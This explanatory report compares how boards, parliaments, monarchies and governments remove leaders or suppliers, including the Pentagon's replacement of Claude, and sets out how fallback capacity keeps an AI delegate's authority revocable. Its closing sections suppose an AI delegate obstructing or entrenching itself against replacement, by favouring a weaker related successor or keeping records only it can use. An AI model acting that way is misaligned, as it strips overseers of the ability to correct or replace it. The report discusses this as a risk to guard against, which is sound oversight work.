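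These votes may be rare because the rule deters attacks on governments, or because the governments were secure anyway. Using data for 1945 to 1990, Piersig found that 6.45% of governments fell early in countries with the constructive rule, while ordinary no-confidence votes removed 18.35% in other countries. The first percentage matches 2 governments out of 31. If that was the count, one more fall would have raised the percentage by half.

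Diermeier, Eraslan and Merlo (2003), in *The Effects of Constitutions on Coalition Governments in Parliamentary Democracies*, used a method similar to that of the structural estimates of chief executive dismissal. They fitted a model of bargaining between parties to data on real coalitions, then changed the constitutional rules in the model. Piersig reports their estimate that without the constructive vote, the German average would fall by 12%, from 727 days to 637. Piersig describes these figures as lengths of the parliamentary term, but they almost certainly refer to governments, since German parliaments usually sit for about four years. On this estimate, the constructive vote adds a modest three months to the average German government.

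The constructive vote of no confidence seems to matter most where extreme parties are strong. Bergmann, Bäck and Saalfeld (2022), in *Party-system polarisation, legislative institutions and cabinet survival in 28 parliamentary democracies, 1945–2019*, studied 752 cabinets. Strong extreme parties made it more likely that a cabinet would be replaced between elections, but less so in countries with a constructive vote. This would be expected if the rule stops parties that agree on nothing else from removing a government together.

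Rubabshi-Shitrit and Hasson point out in *Government Termination and Government Stability* that a longer-lasting government may still be ineffective. Brandt in 1972 and Scholz in late 2024 both held office without a working majority. A company would be in much the same position if its directors had lost confidence in the chief executive but could not agree on a successor.

### The crown-prince problem

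A ruler who names an heir reassures supporters that the regime will survive and go on rewarding them. If there is no heir, supporters have to prepare for a struggle after the ruler's death, and some may stage a coup before then. But an heir also gives the ruler's opponents someone to rally behind, and has a reason to speed up the succession. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952.

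The economist Gordon Tullock proposed that primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, solves both problems. Everyone knows who comes next, and a son is usually young enough to wait for his father to die, whereas a brother close to the ruler's age might never rule if he waited.

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) tests this idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. It counts a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

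| Who took the throne | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eldest son | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Whoever the elite elected | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| The eldest brother | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

States differed in other ways, so Kokkonen and Sundell also compared monarchs within the same state under different succession rules. Compared with election, the risk of deposition at any point in a reign was 66% lower under primogeniture and about 2.6 times as high under succession by brothers. They conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear successor than with one of similar age. This conclusion is less certain than the benefit of primogeniture, because only 12 of the states changed their rule. When the comparison also included differences between states, and allowed for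 parliaments, religion and foreign threats, the difference in risk between succession by brothers and election was no longer statistically clear.

Secure monarchs may also have found it easier to introduce primogeniture, in which case the stability attributed to the rule already existed. Kokkonen and Sundell's method could add to this problem, because they counted a succession law only if at least one succession followed it and the new monarch survived a year on the throne. This excluded primogeniture laws that failed immediately. But they got similar results when they used long periods of primogeniture in practice instead of the written law.

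Monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were four to six times as likely to have been deposed as those whose sons did. This is weaker evidence for Tullock's explanation than it appears, because rebels who overthrow a king have good reason not to crown his son.

The comparison between sons and brothers as heirs is most relevant to a board, because a board wants to be able to dismiss its leader, while a king wants to avoid being deposed. Monarchs whose successor was a brother lost their thrones most often. A brother was usually an adult who could rule at once, while a young son gave the elite certainty about the future but was little use as an immediate replacement. This fits the idea that a ready successor makes removal easier, although the brother might have carried out the removal himself, which a company's heir apparent cannot do without the directors.

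Identifying the successor in advance did not ensure a capable ruler, and Kokkonen and Sundell suggest that primogeniture often produced inexperienced or inept ones. Primogeniture at first made monarchs more vulnerable to foreign enemies, and became an advantage only after 200 or 300 years.

### Named successors in modern dictatorships

In *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, Sharman (2023) cites a 2017 finding by Frantz and Stein that dictatorships with succession rules had fewer attempted coups. One explanation is that members of the elite who expect to benefit from the rules would rather wait than join a plot. A named successor also makes a coup harder, because the plotters have to defeat two people instead of one.

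Sharman argues that the causation may run the other way, because secure dictators are the ones who can safely name a successor. Sharman used machine learning to estimate the risk of a coup in 103 countries, with about 2,400 observations, each covering one country in one year. Dictatorships at higher risk were less likely to have a vice president. A simple comparison would therefore make vice presidents seem to prevent coups even if they had no effect. The same doubt applies to companies, since a chief executive who feels safe has less reason to resist a succession plan.

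Naming one person also disappoints the others. Sharman attributes Robert Mugabe's fall in Zimbabwe in 2017 to his attempt to establish his wife as his successor, which left her rivals no route to power except removing him. Mexico's ruling party avoided this between 1934 and 2000. Each president chose his successor from his cabinet, but made it appear that three or four ministers were in contention until near the end of his term. By the time the losers found out, the party was already organising around the winner. A board can keep several candidates in contention for the same reason, but it needs to know which one would take over if it has to dismiss a leader suddenly.

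A successor also needs enough power to take charge. Meng (2021) argues in *Winning the Game of Thrones* that a good succession rule must protect the incumbent from coups and strengthen the successor enough to enter office peacefully. These aims can conflict. In the *Last step to the throne* model, a successor who has gained some power, but not enough to challenge the ruler, does best to keep a low profile. A board would find it hard to assess a deputy in that position.

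### Andrew Johnson and Benjamin Wade

In May 1868 the US Senate came within one vote of removing President Andrew Johnson. The House had impeached him, mainly for dismissing his war secretary, Edwin Stanton, in defiance of a law that required the Senate's consent. Conviction needed 36 of the 54 senators, and 35 voted for it. Seven Republicans broke with their party to acquit him.

Johnson had no vice president, because he had held that office himself until Abraham Lincoln's assassination. Under the law of the time, Benjamin Wade of Ohio was next in line because he presided over the Senate as its president pro tempore. Wade supported votes for women, high tariffs and stronger rights for workers, which alarmed moderate Republicans.

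Dislike of Wade may have helped Johnson. James Garfield, then a congressman and later president, wrote during the trial that opponents of conviction objected to handing the presidency to a man they considered violent and extreme. The Detroit Post attributed the acquittal to Wade's place in the line of succession. One of the seven, William Pitt Fessenden, had lost the post of president pro tempore to Wade a year earlier.

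But the seven Republicans who voted to acquit had other reasons. Lincoln had appointed Stanton, so it was doubtful whether the law protected him from dismissal by Johnson. Johnson had also reassured moderates by nominating a war secretary they trusted, and he had less than ten months left in office. With a margin of one vote, any of these reasons could have been decisive, as could the prospect of Wade becoming president.

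In the decision rule, an automatic successor reduces the replacement cost, C, because nobody has to search. But if the people voting think little of that successor, S is low as well, and removal may still not be worthwhile.

The United States has since made it easier to have an acceptable successor in place. The 25th Amendment, adopted in 1967, lets the president fill a vacant vice presidency with the approval of both houses of Congress. When Spiro Agnew resigned in October 1973, Richard Nixon nominated Gerald Ford, whom the Senate approved by 92 votes to 3 and the House by 387 to 35. Without Ford, the next in line would have been the Speaker of the House, a Democrat, and Republicans might have been slower to abandon Nixon in August 1974, though the White House tapes probably mattered much more.

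### Britain's operator of last resort

After Britain privatised its railways in the 1990s, private companies ran most passenger trains under fixed-term contracts called franchises. If a franchise ends early, section 30 of the Railways Act 1993 requires the transport secretary to keep the trains running, as DfT Operator's *DFTO and its subsidiary entities tax strategy* (2026) explains. In 2018 the government set up a company, now called DfT Operator, to do this job as the operator of last resort.

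The standby company did not need spare trains or drivers because, in a takeover, one of its subsidiaries takes on the existing staff, train leases and other contracts. Passengers can travel on the same trains the next morning. The owner changes, and sometimes a few senior managers do too. The parent company could therefore stay small. It had 62 staff before its recent expansion, according to DfT Operator's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), while the group employed about 17,000 people in 2025.

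The government used the company four times in its first five years. In June 2018 it took over the London to Edinburgh line, whose private owners had promised larger payments than they could afford. It took over Northern in March 2020, after years of poor service and financial trouble, and Southeastern in October 2021, because its owner had failed to declare more than £25 million it owed taxpayers. In May 2023 the government declined to renew the contract of TransPennine Express, which had been cancelling large numbers of trains.

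These cases show that a minister with a fallback could carry out a threat to remove an operator, but not that the fallback was enough to make the minister act. After a failed timetable change in May 2018, Northern's passengers endured almost two years of disruption before the takeover. Avanti West Coast, one of the least reliable operators in 2022, received a new long-term contract in 2023. The government at the time preferred private operators, so using the fallback would harm it politically, much as dismissing a chief executive can harm directors personally.

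It is also hard to tell what the arrangement saves. The combined net subsidy of the four operators that the company owned throughout the year to March 2026 fell by £64 million from the year before. That fall reflects passenger numbers, fares and timetables as well as ownership, and the figure does not measure the cost of keeping a company on standby.

DfT Operator is no longer mainly a fallback. Under a 2024 law, the government is bringing all the franchises it manages into public ownership, whether or not the private operator has failed. The company had nine operators in July 2026 and added Chiltern Railways in September. Great Western Railway is due to follow on 13 December. In 2027 the company will become part of Great British Railways, a public body that will run both track and trains.

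A minister who is unhappy with Great British Railways will be able to replace its managers, but will no longer have a separate company ready to take over the trains. A board faces the same problem on a smaller scale when it promotes its only ready successor, because it then has nobody in reserve until it prepares another.

### Which features a board could adopt

A constructive vote would be a poor rule for a company. If seven of twelve directors wanted to dismiss the chief executive, but four of them favoured one successor and three another, the chief executive would stay under a rule like Article 67. A strict version would also have blocked about half of the forced exits in Farah and Li's sample.

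Automatic transfer avoids this deadlock. A board can pass a standing resolution that names who becomes acting chief executive if the post falls vacant for any reason. The directors can then vote on the dismissal alone and choose a permanent successor later. The stand-in has already agreed to serve, so nobody has to approach them just before the vote.

The arrangement will work only if the stand-in is acceptable. Directors who dislike the person named may vote to keep a leader they would otherwise dismiss, as some senators may have done in 1868. A board can reduce this risk by voting on the name every year. It also needs to consider people who have no vote, since OpenAI's staff could reject Emmett Shear even though the directors had approved him. In Israel's version of the constructive vote, the prospective prime minister must sign a document that sets out the new government, with the consent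 of every proposed minister attached, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. A board could similarly ask the executives it would most need after a dismissal whether they would work under the stand-in, although they might later change their minds.

The incumbent should not control the fallback. A private train operator had no say over who ran the standby company, and a bank's plan for leaving a technology supplier should not depend on that supplier's goodwill. A chief executive, by contrast, usually decides which deputies get promoted and may sabotage one who becomes a threat. Independent directors can limit this by setting the stand-in's role and pay themselves, or by choosing a fellow director who has run a company as the stand-in.

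Someone from outside the management team will know less about the business. The railway could cope with a new owner overnight because the drivers, signallers and station staff carried on working. But a company whose senior engineers might follow a dismissed leader to a competitor would need to give them reasons to stay before a named stand-in could do much good.

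## What happened when AI systems were withdrawn

Companies, governments and private users have all stopped using AI systems they relied on, sometimes by choice and sometimes because they lost access overnight. Most of these systems were tools or purchased services with little authority to make decisions. The cases therefore show how disruptive or expensive switching can be and how much a fallback helps, but not how a powerful AI delegate would respond to having its authority revoked.

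### GPT-4o, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and on the same day removed GPT-4o, until then the main model in ChatGPT. GPT-5 did better on most technical tests, and users did not have to do anything to switch. But many complained that GPT-5 was colder or that it disrupted ways of working they had built around GPT-4o, and some had come to think of GPT-4o as a friend. Within a day Sam Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and all of them had it within a week.

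OpenAI's users, like its staff during the 2023 board crisis, had no formal vote but could leave. The successor model was ready in every technical sense but failed because the people who had to work with it did not accept it. OpenAI could at least reverse the decision easily because the old model was unchanged and still available, whereas a dismissed leader may have taken another job.

OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o went better. On 29 January 2026 it announced in *Retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI o4-mini in ChatGPT* that it would remove the model on 13 February. Some users protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. By then it had released newer models with a warmer tone that users could adjust, and most users had moved to them while GPT-4o was still available.

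OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates how many people were attached to the model, because only paying subscribers could choose it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users.

### The US government's break with Anthropic

The US armed forces were using Anthropic's Claude models in a war when the government ordered them to stop. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the events that led to this. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of the models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow mass surveillance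 of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the models without restrictions. The second threat implied that the Pentagon needed Claude, although the first implied that it could do without it. Hegseth also said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, but Anthropic was at the time the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

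The lack of a working alternative may have weakened the Pentagon's threat, as the lack of a successor can weaken a board's. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for refusing, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree. Anthropic refused even though the threat was large. It later estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

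On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said Anthropic would continue its services for up to six months. The government still needed help from the supplier it was dismissing. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful, although Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a move to another supplier.

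Keeping Claude for another six months was less risky than keeping a dismissed chief executive in office would be. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and that such a model does not change on its own. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, had first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. The government later dropped that argument and said instead that future versions were the danger.

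### How deeply the Pentagon relied on Claude

Most civilian agencies cut Claude off within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it at once, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude and only then, on 2 March, told staff to "identify potential alternatives". Some work stopped. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause projects it funded in which anyone was using an Anthropic model.

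The Pentagon had built Claude into more of its work. Palantir, a software company, made the Pentagon's Maven Smart System for intelligence analysis and targeting. The system relied on prompts and automated workflows that developers had written with Anthropic's coding tool. Palantir would have to replace the model and rebuild parts of its software, according to a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times. CBS News quotes retired admiral Mark Montgomery as saying the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing analysis that used to take days.

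In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir described replacing the model itself as simple. The harder work was getting security approval for each replacement and reconnecting it to the surrounding software. Staff also had to learn how each replacement went wrong, and the most skilled users had the most to relearn. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, expected staff to keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones.

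An official told Reuters that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Developers stood to lose the software agents they had built to sift data. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to remove Claude slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to remove it in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

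Anyone who expects a revocation to be temporary has little reason to invest in a fallback. The Pentagon encouraged that expectation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a security risk, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin took the email as evidence that the designation was a punishment rather than a response to a real danger. The email is also consistent with the Pentagon wanting to keep the product.

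The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. She would consider exemptions only for critical national security work with no viable alternative. Allowing for exemptions was a sensible precaution in wartime, but it meant the order might not apply to the work that most depended on Claude.

### How long the replacement took

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, but the deal did not provide a working fallback. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). McNamee reported, citing sources in the Washington Post, that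 the military would keep using Claude there until it had a replacement. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

About 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, Michael told reporters, and Maven had moved months earlier. He expected to finish that month, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) reported on 20 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, having missed the deadline by more than a month. The change took nearly eight months from Trump's order. That was still quicker than Joe Saunders, the head of a security contractor, had predicted in March. He thought certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

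The difference between the civilian agencies and the Pentagon suggests that how hard it is to switch depends on how much an organisation has built around a model. But Trump set both timetables himself, so the Pentagon might have moved faster without a six-month allowance. The reports also describe the effects of switching in terms of time and rework, which are hard to compare with the cost of replacing a chief executive.

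Opinions differ on whether the replacements were as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. In March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael had reason to defend his decision, and the contractor's clients had just lost a tool they knew. Both may also have been right when they spoke, since companies released better models between the two statements.

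One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. This comparison is weak evidence about Claude's replacements, because the official attributed the difference to features missing from the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, such as the ability to build agents.

Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of any dispute, because any supplier can fall behind. The government ordered the removal without a fallback ready, so the Pentagon kept the dismissed supplier in place for most of the year, during a war, while it prepared another.

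### What the courts changed

Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled most of them unlawful, in part as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. Her rulings protected Anthropic's other business, but they never required the Pentagon to use Claude and did not stop it from switching to another supplier by lawful means.

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and Anthropic challenged that designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. The court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it 2–1 on 25 September. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects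 the full court to rehear the case.

Other parts of the government had meanwhile returned to Anthropic. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA started using its Mythos model in the spring. In early September, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, declared the company "back on the right side" (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick*). A day later the Pentagon reaffirmed its blacklist (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Unlike a company with one chief executive, a government can dismiss a supplier in one department and keep it in another. Departments that keep the supplier also preserve the skills and software needed to bring it back elsewhere.

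All the known resistance to the removal came from people. Kahn described the Pentagon's Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an independent agent, with no connection to anything that could launch a weapon. It summarised intelligence for officers, who made the decisions, so it had few opportunities to obstruct its replacement even if it had been inclined to. An AI delegate that ran procurement or assigned staff would have more opportunities, and could also make itself harder to replace through its decisions, as Shleifer and Vishny's managers do.

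### Losing a service without warning

Many organisations lose an AI system because someone else switches it off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the ban forced it to take both models down for everyone, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

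Fable 5 came back after 18 days. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* that Mythos 5 returned only for government-approved US organisations, after Lutnick decided that there were "appropriate safeguards". Anthropic had released the models only days before the ban, so customers had had little time to build anything that depended on them. A similar ban after a year of use could have been far more disruptive.

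Technical failures are shorter but more frequent. On 10 June 2025 a routine software update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from the network, and ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on worked poorly for more than ten hours. Such failures can have effects well beyond the companies that pay for the service. Cheng, Lin and Zhao compared stock trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* Trading volume fell during outages, and fell more for companies that had just published news. Some investors had evidently been using ChatGPT to interpret the news, and traded less when it failed instead of reading the news themselves.

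Outages make good natural experiments because they are rarely related to the stock market. But they show only the first few hours, before people have had time to find a substitute.

Italy provided a longer test in 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Some of the recovery may have come from people getting around the block, since Italians also made more use of tools that hide a user's location.

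The initial fall in output did not appear consistently in a later version of the study, which covered more than 36,000 programmers. In that version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got less of their routine work done. The programmers had used ChatGPT for only a few months and still remembered their old ways of working, so the ban shows how people cope when they have barely begun to depend on a tool and can most easily do without it.

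### Whether people can still do the work

If no other AI system is available, the fallback is usually the people who did the work before, who may have lost some of their skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss at four Polish clinics, where doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. From then on, they randomly assigned examinations, by date, to be done with or without the AI's help.

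Budzyń and colleagues compared the three months before the AI arrived with the three months after.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, without the AI's help | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI's help | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI help fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain the fall. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the AI to mark a growth may look less carefully when the AI is off.

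A before-and-after design is vulnerable to other changes that happen at the same time. The clinics did 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, so doctors may have been more hurried or tired. The extra examinations may also have gone mainly to people at lower risk, in which case doctors would have found fewer adenomas per examination even if their skills were unchanged. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors, but could not adjust for everything.

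The third row of the table gives a reason to take this seriously: detection was lower after the AI was introduced, even when doctors had its help, although such systems raise detection in most trials. Loss of skill could explain the drop if it outweighed the AI's help, but a change in patients or workload could also explain it, since that would lower both later figures.

The AI's help was assigned at random in the second period, so comparing the second and third rows is safer. The 3-point gap between them, however, measures only what the AI added. To measure what the doctors had lost, researchers would need to check whether detection also fell over the same months at similar clinics that never introduced the AI. They could also follow the doctors after the AI was removed for good. If detection recovered within weeks, the problem would be a lapse of attention rather than a lost skill, and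 the doctors would be a better fallback than the study suggests.

Randomised experiments avoid the before-and-after problem, though most test people who are still learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, some of whom used GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those with no AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Another group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. These students did 127% better in practice, and their exam results were about the same as those of the students with no AI.

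Programmers show a similar effect. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group had not finished significantly faster. Within that group, people who asked the assistant to explain things generally did better than those who had it write the code.

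Both experiments bear on the risk that, over time, an organisation's new staff may never learn the work. Neither shows that experts forget what they already know. A company could safely withdraw its AI system in the first year, while the old staff are still there, but not ten years later, even though no individual has lost any skill.

Aviation has a longer record of experts handing work to machines. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft had mostly held up, even among those who seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with mental tasks normally handled by the automation, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising when an instrument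 had failed. Pilots who had let their attention wander while the automation flew did worse at these tasks.

The study had no comparison group of pilots who had never used automation, and 16 pilots are too few for a precise estimate. But it suggests that judgement skills are most at risk, and a person would need these most when taking over from an AI delegate that made decisions.

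## Fallback capacity that would make an AI delegate's authority revocable

When a company stops an AI delegate, someone still has to do its work. The manufacturer in the earlier example disbanded its purchasing department. A manager there can stop the AI purchasing system in a minute, but may leave it running despite serious doubts because nobody else can buy parts.

Some delegates don't need a fallback. If an AI system writes a company's advertisements, the company can stop it for a month and lose little. When the work cannot wait, how strong the evidence of a fault must be to justify stopping the delegate depends largely on how good the fallback is.

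### How a fallback changes the decision

In an example with invented numbers, an AI delegate produces work worth 100 a day and would take 60 days to replace fully. The manager suspects a fault that will cause a loss of 20,000 if it is real and the delegate stays in place.

With no fallback, revocation costs 60 days of output, or 6,000. Keeping the delegate costs 20,000 multiplied by the probability that the fault is real, so revocation is worthwhile only if that probability is above 30%. If a fallback can produce 70 a day in the meantime, revocation costs only 30 a day, or 1,800 in total, and the threshold falls to 9%. In general, the threshold is

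T × (d − f) / L

where T is the number of days a full replacement takes, d and f are the daily output of the delegate and the fallback, and L is the possible loss.

| Preparation | Fallback's daily output | Days to replace | Cost of revocation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 6,000 | 30% |
| A fallback | 70 | 60 | 1,800 | 9% |
| A faster replacement | 0 | 20 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Both | 70 | 20 | 600 | 3% |

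A company that cannot afford a standing fallback could therefore get almost the same benefit by arranging the permanent replacement in advance.

The calculation treats revocation as final, but a manager can also suspend the delegate for a week while someone investigates. That costs 700 without a fallback and 210 with one. Boards rarely have this option with a chief executive, who may never regain the staff's confidence after being sent home for a week.

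A fallback also costs money while it is idle. Suppose standby costs 5 a day, or 1,825 a year. The company has already spent this money by the time a suspicion arises, so the expense affects whether it should have a fallback at all, but not the threshold.

If the fault has a 5% chance of being real, the company keeps the delegate with or without a fallback, so the fallback saves nothing. At 20%, an unprepared company keeps the delegate and faces an expected loss of 4,000, while a prepared one revokes the delegate's authority at a cost of 1,800. The saving of 2,200 would pay for 440 days of standby, so the fallback is worth having if such a suspicion arises at least about once every 14 months. At 30% or more, even the unprepared company revokes, and the fallback saves 4,200, enough for 840 days of standby.

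The fallback also helps if the company loses the delegate involuntarily. It saves 70 for each day of an outage, so 26 days of outages a year would cover the cost of standby.

### What a fallback needs

Seven things make a fallback usable. The table applies them to the manufacturer's purchasing system.

| Element | In the purchasing example | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A named successor | Particular people, an earlier model or another supplier's system | The search for a replacement starts only after the delegate stops |
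| Records and credentials held outside the delegate | Open orders, contracts, reasons for past decisions, and passwords | The successor cannot log in, or does not know what the delegate has promised |
| Practised human skills | Staff who regularly choose suppliers themselves | The people meant to take over can no longer do the work |
| A minimum service level | A list of the parts that must keep arriving | The fallback attempts everything and fails at the essentials |
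| Regular live switchovers | The fallback runs real purchasing for several days each quarter | A plan that looks sound on paper fails in use |
| A set trigger and decision-maker | One manager must act if unexplained payments exceed a fixed sum | Everyone waits for more evidence or for someone else to act |
| Protected funding | A budget that the purchasing team cannot cut | The fallback disappears after a few years without an incident |

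Each kind of successor has a different weakness. People are slow and expensive. An earlier version of the same model is cheap and familiar, but the supplier may retire it, and it is no help if the company has fallen out with the supplier. Another supplier's system avoids that problem, but someone must first connect it to the company's software and check its work. This took the Pentagon most of a year when it replaced Claude. A company could use a second system for routine orders and people for unusual ones.

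Records must include the delegate's reasons as well as its decisions. If the delegate stopped buying from a cheap supplier because the parts cracked, a successor who sees only the list of orders may go back to that supplier. The company must also be able to cancel the delegate's access, or it could end up with two buyers placing orders.

The fall in detection among Polish endoscopists suggests that staff keep their skills only by using them. Since judgement probably fades faster than routine technique, staff should make some decisions from start to finish before they see the delegate's answer. In the illustration, giving a tenth of the work to staff who are 70% as productive as the delegate reduces output by 3 a day. But a team that normally handles a tenth of the orders cannot suddenly handle most of them, so the company would have to train more people than it usually needs, perhaps by rotating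 staff from other departments through purchasing.

The minimum service level matters more when replacing an AI delegate than it did for Britain's railway operator of last resort, which inherited the drivers and station staff. An organisation that revokes an AI delegate's authority loses the system that both managed the work and did it, so it has to decide in advance which work it can drop.

A live switchover can reveal dependencies that nobody has written down, such as a warehouse program that reads the delegate's forecasts every night. It also measures the fallback's real output, which managers would otherwise have to guess. An hour-long test is too short, because backlogs and staff fatigue take days to develop.

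The manager has to accept many false alarms. If the probability of a fault is just above the 9% threshold, about nine in ten revocations will prove unnecessary, even though each was sensible at the time. A manager who expects blame for these will wait. If the manager treats possible embarrassment as equivalent to a cost of 2,000, the threshold rises from 9% to 19%. A fallback does not remove this personal burden, which directors also face when dismissing a leader. A trigger agreed in advance can reduce it, because the manager is then following a rule.

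Once the fallback has taken over, the company needs to start preparing a new fallback immediately. Otherwise it may hesitate to revoke authority again, as boards do after relying on an interim chief executive.

### Why the delegate should not pick, train or assess its successor

A chief executive who wants to stay has a reason to favour a mediocre successor, but an AI delegate could favour one even without a motive. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used language models to grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

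A grader that makes the same mistake as a candidate will mark the wrong answer as correct, and it will mark a right answer as wrong if it would have got the question wrong itself. A delegate that assessed its possible successors would therefore tend to prefer a weaker model related to itself over a better unrelated one. Kim and colleagues advise checking such grades against known correct answers. The manufacturer could do this by testing each candidate on old purchasing decisions with known results.

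Training a replacement raises a similar problem. If the delegate has been overpaying one supplier for years, a successor that learns from its past orders will treat the high price as normal, and so will new staff who learn the job by watching it. A delegate could also keep its records in a form only it can use, like the secretary in Shleifer and Vishny's example whose filing nobody else can follow.

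The delegate still has more information about the work than anyone else, so excluding it altogether would be wasteful. It can write handover notes and answer questions. The company can then test the notes by running a switchover in which the fallback works from them while the delegate is unavailable.

### Whether the successor has the same faults

A fallback is little use if it has the same fault as the system it replaces. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested this with two of Meta's Llama models, using the larger as a fallback for the smaller. The models had to write short programs without recommending software packages that do not exist or look suspicious, since attackers can register an invented name and fill the package with malicious code. The smaller model failed repeatedly on 86 of 300 requests. The larger one attempted 85 of these and failed on 71, or 84%.

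That figure probably overstates the problem. Many of the requests were deliberate traps that any model might have failed. Some of the failures may also have been errors in the detector. Of the 179 package names it flagged, 36 were "pil", which is what programmers correctly write to use the image library Pillow. Because both models were from the same family, the test does not show how much better an unrelated fallback would have done.

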